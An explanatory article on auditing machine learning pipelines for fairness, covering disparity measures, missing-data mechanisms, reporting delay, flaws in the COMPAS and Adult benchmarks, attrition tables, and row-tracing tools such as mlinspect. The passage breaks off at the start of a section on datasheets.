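# Auditing a machine learning pipeline for fairness, from data collection to imputation

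## What a fairness audit measures and what the pipeline is

A fairness audit of a machine learning system checks whether the system treats groups of people differently, and by how much. A machine learning model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, for example to score loan applicants, flag patients for extra care or rank job candidates. The auditor groups people by a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age band, and compares a rate across the groups. Most audits focus on the model and its output. A pipeline-aware audit also looks for the cause of a difference in the pipeline, which is the series of steps from choosing what to predict, through producing the data and the model, to using the predictions.

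In lending, such audits are older than the research field that studies them. US law has forbidden discrimination in credit for about fifty years. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders comply. Everyone they spoke to at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending unit. Staff typically rate a model by risk, check its input variables for stand-ins for race or sex, and test the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for unequal outcomes. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for "disparate impact" (unequal effects, whatever the intent) from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts have consistently found that the Act itself forbids disparate impact.

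### One record, from event to decision

The easiest way to see the stages of a pipeline is to follow one person through them. Suppose a bank wants a model to help decide who gets a loan. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019, revised 2021) uses the same running example. The model's training data will include the history of a nurse who borrowed from the bank three years ago. She missed one payment, in a month when her employer paid her late, and then repaid the loan in full.

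*Task definition* comes first. The bank wants to lend to creditworthy people, but the team can't measure creditworthiness directly, so it picks a measurable outcome instead, such as whether the borrower ever missed a payment. This outcome is the label, which the model learns to predict. The nurse is a failure under this label but would be a success if the team had chosen "repaid in full". The team also decides which facts about a person the model may use and which people it will make predictions about.

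At *collection*, the team decides whose records to gather. If it uses the records of the bank's past borrowers, the data include the nurse but not her brother. The bank turned him down, so nobody knows whether he would have repaid.

*Reporting* is the step that turns an event into a database entry. Someone has to fill in a form, enter a result or send a file. The nurse left the income box on her application blank, and the bank learned of her second loan, from another lender, months after she took it out.

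*Preprocessing* turns the raw entries into something a model can use. The team might merge detailed occupations into broad ones, so that the nurse becomes a "health worker", and rescale incomes to lie between 0 and 1. The team must also handle missing values. Complete-case analysis drops every row that has one, including the nurse's, while *imputation* fills each blank with an estimate, such as the average income of health workers.

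For *training*, the team splits the records. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, 600 of 1,000 records are used to train the model, 100 to compare versions of it, and 300 are held out for the final test. *Evaluation* uses those 300. The choice of measure matters here too, because applicants worry about the lender refusing people who would have repaid, while the lender may worry more about approving people who will not repay.

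The last stage is *use*. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, the bank sets a cut-off, and a loan officer sees a recommendation and may or may not follow it. The new applicants may differ from past borrowers. The bank's decisions also determine whose repayment histories it will have when it trains the next model.

### Disparity, selection rate and true positive rate

A disparity is a difference between two groups in a measured rate, and it does not require a model. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the medical records of more than five million US patients. They treat any comparison of a health outcome's prevalence across racial groups over a stated period as a disparity assessment. Their example is the gap between White and Black patients in diagnoses of high blood pressure in the first quarter of 2018.

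Where there is a model, auditors commonly compare two rates. Take an invented test set of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, for whom the bank knows the outcome:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 45 | 25 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 15 | 25 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 5 | 5 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 35 | 45 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, here for approval. It is (45 + 5)/100 = 50% for group A and (25 + 5)/100 = 30% for group B, a disparity of 20 percentage points. The true positive rate is the share of borrowers who repaid whom the model approves. It is 45/60 = 75% for group A and 25/50 = 50% for group B, so the true positive rate difference is 25 percentage points. The model would refuse half of the borrowers who repaid in group B and a quarter of those in group A.

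In the notation of Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y the true outcome and S the group, with 1 standing for the favourable outcome and for the privileged group. The two differences are then

selection rate difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)

true positive rate difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0)

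Researchers call a selection rate difference of zero "demographic parity". The requirement that true positive rates be equal goes back to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who also proposed a stricter criterion, equalized odds, under which the false positive rates must match as well. (In the table those are 5/40 = 12.5% and 5/50 = 10%.)

The two measures can agree or disagree. In an example from Google's *Fairness* lesson, a model selects 16 of 64 people in the majority group and 9 of 36 in the minority, or 25% of each. Those selected include 6 of the 18 qualified people in the majority and 3 of the 9 in the minority, so the true positive rate is 33% in both groups. If the model replaced the three qualified minority members with three unqualified ones, the minority's selection rate would stay at 25% but its true positive rate would fall to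 zero. The selection rate alone can therefore miss a model that picks well in one group and badly in another. The true positive rate, however, depends on the label being correct. If the bank's label wrongly marks people like the nurse as failures, and there are more of them in group B, their refusals never count as errors.

Some auditors divide the selection rates instead of subtracting them, which gives 30/50 = 0.6, and treat anything under 0.8 as a warning. That threshold comes from US federal employment guidelines. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, calls its use wrong in many other settings. Even within employment law, a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself prove discrimination.

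A single overall figure can also exaggerate a disparity or hide one. Fairlearn's developers cite the 1973 graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had the higher acceptance rate overall but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, who had tended to apply to the more competitive ones. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited seven stages of a public employment agency's hiring pipeline in Barcelona, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at only 0.786 times the rate of men. People aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, were absent from the pipeline. Finding that absence required a comparison with the city's labour force survey, because selection rates cover only the candidates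 present.

### Why a value is missing

Most real data has blanks like the nurse's income, and the right treatment depends on why they are blank. Statisticians distinguish three missingness mechanisms, which have confusing names, especially the second. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) traces this classification to work by Rubin in 1976.

Values are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when they go missing purely by chance. For example, if a bank's post room loses a bundle of application forms from a random sample of all applicants, the bank has less data, but the loss doesn't systematically skew it.

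Values are *missing at random* (MAR) when other facts on file explain which ones are missing. Say a clinic orders a blood pressure reading as a matter of routine only for older patients, and for younger ones just now and then. Blood pressure rises with age, so the readings on file run too high. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, simulated a case of this kind. Among their patients without heart disease, the young averaged 110 mmHg and lacked a reading 80% of the time, while the elderly averaged 120 and lacked one 20% of the time. With equal numbers of young and old, the true average would be 115 and the average of the recorded readings 118. But within either age group the patients with a reading resemble those without one, so an analyst who knows everybody's age can correct the figure. (If the clinic never tested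 anyone young, there would be no young readings to correct it with.)

Values are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the missing value itself affects whether it is missing. For example, some applicants withhold their income because it is high. Even among people of the same age, occupation and district, those who left the income field blank then earn more on average than those who filled it in, and the other recorded data cannot show how much more.

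Let M = 1 when a value is missing. Under MCAR, the probability that M = 1 is unrelated to any of the data. Under MAR, it may vary with the observed data, but once those are fixed it does not vary with the unobserved values. Under MNAR, it varies with the unobserved values even when the observed data are fixed.

Whether a value is missing often depends partly on group membership. Bhatti and colleagues give the example of a survey in which the chance that a person's education level is missing depends only on their race. Such values are missing at random (MAR), and the pattern would be easy to overlook in a table that reports only the overall percentage of blanks.

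An auditor can rule out MCAR if, for instance, blanks are plainly more common among the young. But the auditor can't tell MAR from MNAR using the data on file, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth explain, because the test would need the values that nobody recorded. The analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the data came about. Recording more about each person helps, because a pattern that looks like MNAR may turn out to be MAR once the comparison accounts for sex or other illnesses.

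### Static datasets and timestamped records

Some missing values are only late and turn up eventually. Whether an auditor can use this depends on the form of the data. A static dataset is one fixed copy, with one row per person and the latest value in each cell. Timestamped records keep every addition and change with its date, so the auditor can rebuild the file as it stood on any earlier day.

A doctor might diagnose a patient with high blood pressure in February, but the patient's race might not reach the database until October. A static copy made in December contains both facts. An analyst comparing diagnosis rates by race in April would have had to leave this patient out, but an auditor couldn't discover that from the December copy. With timestamped records, the auditor can rerun the comparison using only the data available in April and compare the result with the one from the complete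 data.

Gosciak and colleagues could do this because their source, the American Family Cohort, adds a new dated entry whenever a practice changes a patient's information and never overwrites the old one. But the dates mark when the information reached the data provider, which may be some time after the patient gave it to the doctor. Late values still partly get around the problem that Bhaskaran and Smeeth describe, because an auditor can check whether people whose values came late differ from those whose values came promptly, though the auditor cannot examine values that never arrive.

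### Where the approach came from, and the basic loop

Suresh and Guttag object to the common practice of blaming a model's disparities on "biased data", because that explanation ignores the steps by which people made the data. They give two imagined examples. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model had too few examples, and it improves when she adds records of more women who had heart attacks. In the second, her colleague finds that his model rates women as less suitable for a job, but adding more women to the data changes nothing. His model learned from ratings assigned by human assessors, and the added ratings had the same slant.

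They formalize this by writing the pipeline as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* draws people from the population, and a measurement function *t* turns what the team wants to know, such as whether a candidate is qualified, into a label it can record, such as the candidate's rating. Collecting more data changes *s*, but if the fault is in *t*, every new record passes through the same faulty step.

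*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) listed six sources of harm, and its 2021 revision added a seventh, learning bias. Historical bias is present even in accurate data if the world the data describe is unjust. Representation bias comes from a sample with too few people from some group. Measurement bias comes from labels or inputs that are poor proxies for what they are meant to measure, or are poorer proxies for one group than another. Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups that need different ones. Learning bias arises when a modelling choice, such as the objective the model optimises, widens a performance gap. Evaluation bias comes from test data that don't represent the people the model will be used on, and deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than its intended purpose. Suresh and Guttag deliberately supply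 no checklist of remedies because, they argue, it would suggest a general solution where none exists.

That leaves the practitioner with a good vocabulary but little procedure. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, called for turning pipeline-aware fairness into usable methods and described the basic audit as a loop. The team finds an undesirable disparity, forms a hypothesis about which choice in the pipeline contributed to it, changes that choice, and measures again. It repeats this until the result is acceptable, and keeps testing once the model is in use.

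In the bank example, the loop starts from the 25-point difference in true positive rates. The team might hypothesize that borrowers in group B leave the income box blank more often and that the imputed average understates their incomes. To test this, the team obtains the real incomes for a sample of them, or imputes differently, then retrains the model and recomputes the difference. If the difference hardly changes, the team examines another choice, perhaps the label that counts a single missed payment as failure.

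The second step, forming the hypothesis, is harder than it sounds. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine learning course, a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline with examples of how choices at each stage cause harm. The students then worked in teams to explain a harm in a field they chose. One team said that a child welfare tool harmed Black communities because it had only three racial categories, though the number of categories could not plausibly have caused the harm. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data.

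## Why a finished dataset can hide the cause of a disparity

To explain a disparity, a team needs evidence about the steps that produced the data. Most fairness research starts from a static dataset, which lacks much of that evidence. Different steps can produce identical datasets, and analyzing the dataset alone then cannot show which steps occurred, even though each possibility may call for a different remedy.

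### What a static dataset loses

Suppose a bank logs every change to a loan application. The log for one invented applicant might look like this:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Monthly income 3,000; other loans 0; race blank |
| 9 March | Monthly income changed to 2,400 |
| 12 March | Loan approved |
| 20 August | Race entered as Black |

A static copy made in December has a single row: income 2,400, other loans 0, race Black, approved. An auditor can't tell from that row when each value arrived, as with the late race entry in the blood pressure example.

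The dataset also no longer contains the applicant's stated income, which a loan officer cut by a fifth after looking at a payslip. If officers ask for payslips more often from applicants in group B, they will correct more overstated incomes in that group than in group A. A model trained on these incomes may then approve fewer people in group B. In December, the auditor would see only that group B has lower recorded incomes.

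Deleted rows can leave no trace. If 5% of applications from group A and 20% of those from group B have a blank income, and an analyst deletes all of those applications, the remaining file has no blanks and looks cleaner than the original.

The zero for other loans may mean that the applicant has none, or that a lender never reported one. If the lenders that serve group B report less often, more of group B's zeros are missing values recorded as zero, and the model will learn from a column that means different things in the two groups.

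### Why delay shows only across several dates

A value's reporting delay is *t*₁ − *t*₀, where *t*₀ is the first date on which it could have been recorded and *t*₁ is the date on which it became available. A static copy made on date *T* contains the value if *t*₁ ≤ *T* and a blank otherwise, so the auditor learns only whether the value had arrived by *T*. The auditor can't distinguish the applicant's race, which took 170 days to arrive, from a value entered on the first day, or a value that will arrive next week from one that never will.

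Even with two copies of the dataset, an auditor can't detect delays in recording race without matching the people in them. Suppose a clinic has race on file for 700 of its 1,000 patients in April and for 900 of 1,200 in December. Perhaps the clinic filled in race for 200 of the original patients, and the 200 new ones are all blank. Or perhaps the new patients all gave their race on arrival, and the original 300 blanks are still blank. Race was recorded late for 200 patients in the first case and for none in the second. Gosciak and colleagues, who measured such delays in health records, therefore argue that an auditor can recognise delay only by following the same individuals through successive records.

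In reporting delay, the people stay the same and only the completeness of their records changes. This is easy to confuse with changes in fairness over time. Liu and co-authors' 2018 work on the "delayed impact" of fair machine learning is about the later consequences of decisions. For example, lending more to a disadvantaged group can leave some of its members worse off, because borrowers who default end up with lower credit scores. D'Amour and co-authors simulated this kind of feedback over many rounds of decisions. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, class Liu and co-authors' paper with work on how decisions change the people who come up for decision later.

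Let *D*(*p*, *r*) be the disparity in period *p*, computed from the records available on date *r*. Research on long-term fairness compares different periods, usually treating the records as complete, whereas a study of delay keeps *p* fixed and varies *r*. Suppose a hospital reports in April that the gap between two groups in the first quarter was 4 percentage points, and in July that the gap in the second quarter was 7. To check whether the gap widened, an analyst can recompute the first-quarter figure using the records available in July. If the recomputed gap is also 7 points, the apparent change came at least partly from late data.

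### A test of the argument on missing rows

Goel and colleagues worked out mathematically what an analyst can and can't recover when rows have been removed. They studied datasets that include only people who received a favorable decision in the past, such as loan files with no refused applicants.

Take 100 people in each of two groups, all of whom would repay a loan. The numbers are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
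|---|---|---|
| Bank approved them in the past, so they are on file | 80 | 50 |
| On file, and the new model approves them | 72 | 45 |
| Not on file, and the new model approves them | 4 | 10 |

An audit of the file finds a true positive rate of 90% for both group A (72/80) and group B (45/50), so it shows no disparity. Among everyone who would repay, the rates are 76% for group A and 55% for group B, a gap of 21 points. The audit misses this gap because the file leaves out the people the model is most likely to refuse, and it leaves out more of them in group B.

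More data of the same kind would not fix this. The auditor wants P(Ŷ | Y, S), but the file only provides P(Ŷ | Y, S, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the past decision was favourable. Goel and colleagues prove that when the past decision and the new prediction depend on the same features, the second does not generally approach the first as the sample grows. The same is true of selection rates.

What an analyst can learn from past decisions depends on who made them. If an algorithm decided who got a loan using only features that are in the file, then among people with the same features, those who got a loan were no more likely to repay than those who didn't. The analyst can therefore learn how likely people with given features are to repay, as long as some approved borrowers have those features. But human decision-makers often use information that nobody wrote down. A judge, for instance, may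 notice that a defendant's family came to court. If such information also affects the outcome directly, the analyst can't recover the relationship between the recorded features and the outcome, even from unlimited data. The file may have the same columns in both cases, so the auditor has to find out how the organisation made its decisions.

Goel and colleagues also ran existing fairness algorithms on training data with rows missing. On one dataset, an algorithm designed to equalise selection rates left a gap of about 2 percentage points in the training data and about 27 in the test data.

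### Where the research effort has gone

Few researchers have built tools for tracing a disparity back to a step in the pipeline. Black and colleagues searched eight conferences and Google Scholar for fairness papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and screened about 1,000. About 300 dealt with a cause of unfairness at some stage of the pipeline. Of those, 52 (17%) offered a way to measure whether a pipeline choice leads to unfair results. The count excludes another 15 measurement papers that only proposed new fairness metrics.

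The largest share of the effort went into statistical modelling, especially methods for correcting a model. Black and colleagues found no tool that helps practitioners work out how their preprocessing choices affect fairness. Many studies of how teams collect data relied on interviews, so they tended to miss technical faults, such as a failure to match two records of the same person. These counts give only a rough picture, because they stop in 2022 and assigning a paper to a stage takes some judgement.

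### Faults in the standard benchmarks

The concentration on modelling would matter less if the datasets that researchers share were sound. Two of the most popular have serious faults.

COMPAS is a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on people whom Broward County, Florida, screened with it in 2013 and 2014, and reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Many researchers have since tested fairness methods on ProPublica's file on who reoffended within two years.

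Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file applies the two-year rule unevenly. ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone screened after 1 April 2014 for two full years. It dropped such people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. A man screened in October 2014 and rearrested the next spring is in the file, while a man screened on the same day who stayed out of trouble is not. As a result the file has 998 reoffenders too many, out of 7,214 people. Removing them gives these figures:

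| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Reoffended within two years, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Reoffended within two years, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

How much the error matters depends on the measure. ProPublica's best-known finding, the higher false positive rate for Black defendants, does not change, because that rate counts only people who did not reoffend and the extra rows are all for people who did. The racial gap in reoffending barely changes. But removing the extra rows lowers the share of people rated high risk who went on to reoffend from 61% to 52%, so the error affects anyone who studies that measure or trains a model on the file. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, used ProPublica's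 data in its rebuttal and did not notice the error.

The other dataset, Adult, comes from a 1994 US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. The paper also shows that the threshold is an odd choice, since the median income at the time was $26,000. The threshold was at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

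Models look unusually accurate for the disadvantaged groups. A standard model is right for 85% of people overall, but for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Much of this accuracy reflects how often the correct answer is "no" in these groups. Predicting "no" for every Black person, for example, would already be right about 88% of the time.

Adult records only whether each person's income exceeded $50,000, so researchers could not try another threshold. To restore the actual incomes, Ding and colleagues had to work out which survey the data came from and match Adult's columns against more than 400 candidate variables. When they varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, the size of the disparities changed substantially, as did the effect of methods for reducing them. Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. Ding and colleagues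 still could not reproduce the original row filter exactly, and ended up with 49,531 rows instead of 48,842.

Researchers also introduce faults of their own. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 papers. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, 38 deleted some racial groups, 20 merged groups and only one kept all six. For half of the experiments with a prediction task, a reader could at best guess which features the researchers had used. Ten of the 22 papers on the German Credit dataset reported taking sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it.

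To see whether such choices affect conclusions, Simson and colleagues examined Bank, a dataset of sales calls by a Portuguese bank. Nine papers had used seven different versions of it, which varied, for example, in the age that divided "young" customers from "old" ones. The team trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.747 (1 would mean identical rankings). The fairness rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, which is almost no agreement. The second-fairest model in one version was the second-least fair in another. Their main sample of papers ends in 2021, but they found largely the same habits when they checked papers from 2023.

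### What FairGround changes

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with shared code for downloading, cleaning and splitting them. The code records choices that papers used to leave out, such as which columns to use and how to fill in missing values, so another team can repeat or vary them. FairGround also lists versions of a dataset separately, including the four called Bank, and can calculate the share of missing values in each group.

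The larger collection also allows a better test of methods for reducing unfairness. FairGround tested seven of them on 136 combinations of a dataset and one or more protected attributes. No method was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably across combinations. A method that performs best on Adult and COMPAS may therefore do poorly on other datasets.

FairGround makes it much easier to check how data was processed after release, but it can't restore information the publishers discarded, and it doesn't include the histories of individual values. It keeps ProPublica's original COMPAS data, so users presumably still have to correct the follow-up error themselves. Because many fairness methods accept only two groups, its experiments merged racial categories into a majority and a minority, much as the earlier papers did.

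### What auditors can still do with static data

A static dataset is easy to store and publish, and it is less likely to identify people than a dated history of their medical visits or debts. Shared datasets also let researchers compare methods on the same cases. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes Adult, COMPAS and a corrected version of German Credit because they are the field's de facto benchmark, though it acknowledges their problems.

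A static file can also be of high quality. Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey, which US law requires people to answer. The replacements cover every state and span five years. Researchers can use them to study change from year to year, but not delay, because each year's file describes a different sample of households.

Some faults are visible in the file itself. Barenstein found the COMPAS error by plotting defendants by the week of their screening. Everyone in the two-year file who was screened after 1 April 2014 is a reoffender, which is not believable. An auditor can also count blanks by group, look for suspicious numbers of zeros, or compare the groups' sizes with a census. The Data Bias Profile offers checks for finished data. Even visible faults can go unnoticed if nobody checks for them, and researchers had been using the COMPAS file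 for about three years when Barenstein published the error.

An auditor can calculate how much a fault might matter even when it leaves no visible sign. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 benchmark datasets for three problems: a label that is a poor proxy, a sample skewed by past selection, and another policy of the organisation that affects the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates, which affect who manages to repay. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. Their method, sensitivity analysis, needs only each person's group, outcome and prediction. The auditor assumes a strength for a problem, and the method gives the range of values the fairness measure could then take. In their tests, this range was often too wide to be useful. Differences in selection rate were the most robust measure, and measures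 based on how often a group's predictions prove correct were the least robust.

A simple version of this calculation works for the loan example above. Suppose the auditor has only the file, which shows a 90% true positive rate for group B, and assumes that half of the group's good borrowers are missing from it. That assumption has to come from outside the file. The rate for all of the group's good borrowers is then 45% if the model would refuse everyone missing, and 95% if it would approve them all. To narrow the range, the auditor would need the refused applications, and even those would not show who would have repaid.

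## Mapping the pipeline and choosing what to test

An audit begins with a written account of how the dataset was made, because the finished file doesn't show this. For each step, the auditor records who did it and when, how many people from each group were in the data before and after, and the supporting evidence, such as a form, a contract or a line of code. The account also helps the auditor decide what to test, since a pipeline contains far more choices than a team can feasibly change one at a time.

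An investigation of the online lender Upstart shows how slow testing can be without such a guide. In 2020, Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax to examine its lending model for racial discrimination. The NAACP was concerned about inputs such as the name of an applicant's college. Black and colleagues recount that the investigators found a gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then trained models on different combinations of inputs and measured the gap for each. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart updated its own model before they had finished. Black and colleagues suggest that looking for the cause across the whole pipeline might have produced a better model sooner, which is plausible but untested.

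### Pipeline Cards

To guide such a search, Black and colleagues drew up Pipeline Cards, a list of questions about every stage from whether machine learning suits the problem to how the organisation will monitor the model. For collection and preprocessing, the cards mostly leave the choice of evidence to the user. At a bank, it might look like this:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
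| Which population should the data cover, and who might be left out? | Counts by group, compared with a census or a register of all applicants |
| Are people in the data only if they met some condition, such as signing a release form? | The query that selected the records, and the number who failed the condition in each group |
| Is some information, such as home addresses, better for some groups, and why? | A sample checked against a second source, and interviews with the staff who enter it |
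| Does matching people across datasets work equally well for every group? | Match rates by group, and a hand check of some matched and unmatched records |
| How does the team handle missing or damaged data, and whom does this affect most? | The code or written rule, and blanks by column and group before any cleaning |
| Do transformations of the data work equally well for everyone? | Error rates by group on cases with a known answer |
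| Do the constructed features mean the same thing in every group? | For "distance from home", the age of the address on file, by group |

An answer is useful only if somebody can check it. If a manager says "We match customers on name and date of birth," the auditor needs match rates by group to see whether the matching works equally well for everyone. The cards give examples of how matching might fail some groups. Women may appear under a maiden name in one file and a married name in another, and a loading program that rejects "special characters" may drop people whose names have accents. A manager might not know about the loading program, so the auditor should also ask for its error log.

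### An attrition table

The quickest way to use these counts is an attrition table, which lists how many people in each group remain after each step. Suppose the bank starts with 12,000 applicants, links them to records from a credit bureau and then drops every incomplete row:

| | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16.7% |
| After linkage | 9,500 (95% kept) | 1,700 (85% kept) | 15.2% |
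| After dropping incomplete rows | 8,550 (90% kept) | 1,190 (70% kept) | 12.2% |

To compare the steps, the auditor divides B's retention rate by A's, which gives 0.85/0.95 = 0.89 for linkage and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for dropping rows. A ratio of 1 would mean that a step keeps both groups at the same rate. The ratio for dropping rows is further from 1, so the auditor should look at the dropped rows first. That step also has the larger gap in head count. At A's retention rates, linkage would have lost 200 fewer people from B, and dropping rows would have removed 340 fewer of the 1,700 who reached that step. The dropped rows are also probably still on the bank's computers, so they are easy to examine.

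The table shows the stage at which people drop out of the data, but the cause may be at an earlier stage. For example, a row may be incomplete because another lender never sent its data, but the loss becomes visible only when the cleaning script deletes the row.

A group's smaller share of the training data does not by itself make a model unfair. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets but left the test data intact. In other runs, they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or varied how well the other inputs revealed group membership. Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, but wrong labels combined with inputs that revealed group membership could do far more harm.

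However, they removed a sample of the group, whereas a cleaning rule removes a particular kind of person. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) found that deleting incomplete rows can bias a model's predictions. The auditor should therefore also record the outcomes of the people lost at each step. If 80% of B's 1,190 remaining applicants repaid a loan but 60% of the 510 dropped applicants did, deleting them raised the group's recorded repayment rate from 74% to 80%.

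### Turning a suspicion into a hypothesis

The auditor now knows where to look but still needs an explanation to test. The 37 students in Black and colleagues' classroom study struggled with this, despite their training in machine learning. Some had trouble even describing the prediction task. On the organ transplant team, some members thought the model would decide who *should* receive an organ, and others thought it would predict who *would*. The housing team named "price discrepancies" as the harm without saying who suffered from them. The finance team attributed unequal lending to "biases of developers".

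The course was an elective, so the students were probably more interested in such harms than most people with their training. But they had only 30 minutes and were discussing a field in general. A professional team examining a real pipeline might do better.

Several teams blamed "biased data", which Black and colleagues consider correct but too general to act on. For the bank, a testable version might be:

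> Dropping incomplete applications removed 30% of group B's records but only 10% of group A's. Many of the people removed had irregular incomes and repaid their loans, so the model learned from too few such cases and now refuses similar applicants. If we keep these records, mark the missing incomes as missing and retrain, the true positive rate difference will fall from 25 percentage points to 15 or less.

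This version of the explanation can be tested, in part before anyone retrains a model. It is wrong if few of the dropped applicants had irregular incomes or if few of them repaid.

If it survives, the team trains one model with the incomplete records and one without, and tests both on the same applicants. The test set has to include people with incomplete applications, because they are the people the model is suspected of refusing. The team should also repeat the training several times with different random seeds. If the gap changes by 4 points when only the seed changes, a fall of 3 points is weak evidence that the incomplete records made a difference.

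### Tools that follow rows through the code

An auditor can count rows by hand for a pipeline with two steps, but a real script may have dozens. mlinspect, an open-source tool for the programming language Python, does the counting automatically. Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, presented it in 2021. Their example is a script that predicts which patients are at risk of serious complications, and the resulting model must miss such patients at similar rates in every combination of age group and race. The tool works as follows:

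1. Before the script runs, mlinspect wraps each function call in extra code that captures the data going in and coming out.
2. During a single run, it translates the calls it recognises into standard operations. For example, "merge" in pandas, a popular library for handling tables, becomes a join of two tables. The operations form a map of the data's route from the input files to the model.
3. It attaches a note to each row, such as an identifier or the patient's age group and race, and carries the note from one operation to the next. Filters and joins can remove or rearrange rows, so mlinspect adds a temporary identifier column to match the rows that come out with those that went in.
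4. After each operation, it counts the rows in each group.
5. It compares each group's share before and after, and warns the user if the change exceeds a threshold.

mlinspect needs the notes because the example script deletes the age column before it keeps only patients from certain counties. If those counties have younger populations, the filter removes older patients, but the table no longer contains anyone's age. mlinspect saves each patient's age group when the script deletes the column, so it can still count the groups after the filter.

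The tool can also check for problems other than lost rows. In the same script, it checks whether the model uses race as an input, which may be illegal, and whether the script fails to convert some surnames into numbers because the conversion table lacks rare non-Western names.

In the bank's attrition table, a threshold of 2 percentage points would trigger a warning for the dropped rows, where group B lost 3.0 points, but not for linkage, where it lost 1.5. A group could lose 1 point at each of ten steps without triggering a warning. Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, acknowledges that mlinspect examines operations one at a time. The auditor can catch such cumulative losses by also comparing the first count with the last.

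mlinspect needs code built from standard operations. That covers a lot of existing work: in an analysis of several million notebooks (files that mix code with its results), more than half used pandas and over 80% of the code had few or no loops and branches. But the 2021 version did not support loops, branches or functions that a team had written itself. Its experiments measured running time, which grew in proportion to the number of rows, and not whether people found more faults with the tool than without it.

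A successor, mlwhatif, automates the next step of the audit loop. It changes a copy of the pipeline, for instance by cleaning the data differently, then runs the copy and reports the effect on accuracy or a fairness measure. When several versions share a step, it computes that step only once to save time. Grafberger also proposes "shadow pipelines", which would test changes in the background while a data scientist works and suggest improvements to the code.

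More recent research aims for finer detail and wider coverage. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a method that records each row's history and infers each cell's, so an auditor could trace a single income figure. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) proposes XProv, a tool for tracking data through scripts that combine several libraries.

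mlinspect and mlwhatif start with the files that the script reads, so they miss anything that happened earlier. If a database administrator exported only customers with open accounts, everyone else is already absent from the tool's first count. An income that a loan officer corrected, or a zero for a loan that nobody reported, looks like any other value. The auditor therefore needs a count by group from the source system, to put at the top of the attrition table, and has to ask people about the rest. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, in *mlinspect*, a shorter paper on the tool, concede that nobody can fully automate the detection of bias.

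### Whether datasheets change practice

Documents may be the only record of what happened before the code ran. The best-known format is Datasheets for Datasets, a worksheet by Gebru and co-authors that people complete when they create a dataset. It includes questions such as how they collected the data. Pipeline Cards refer teams to this worksheet if they gather their own data.

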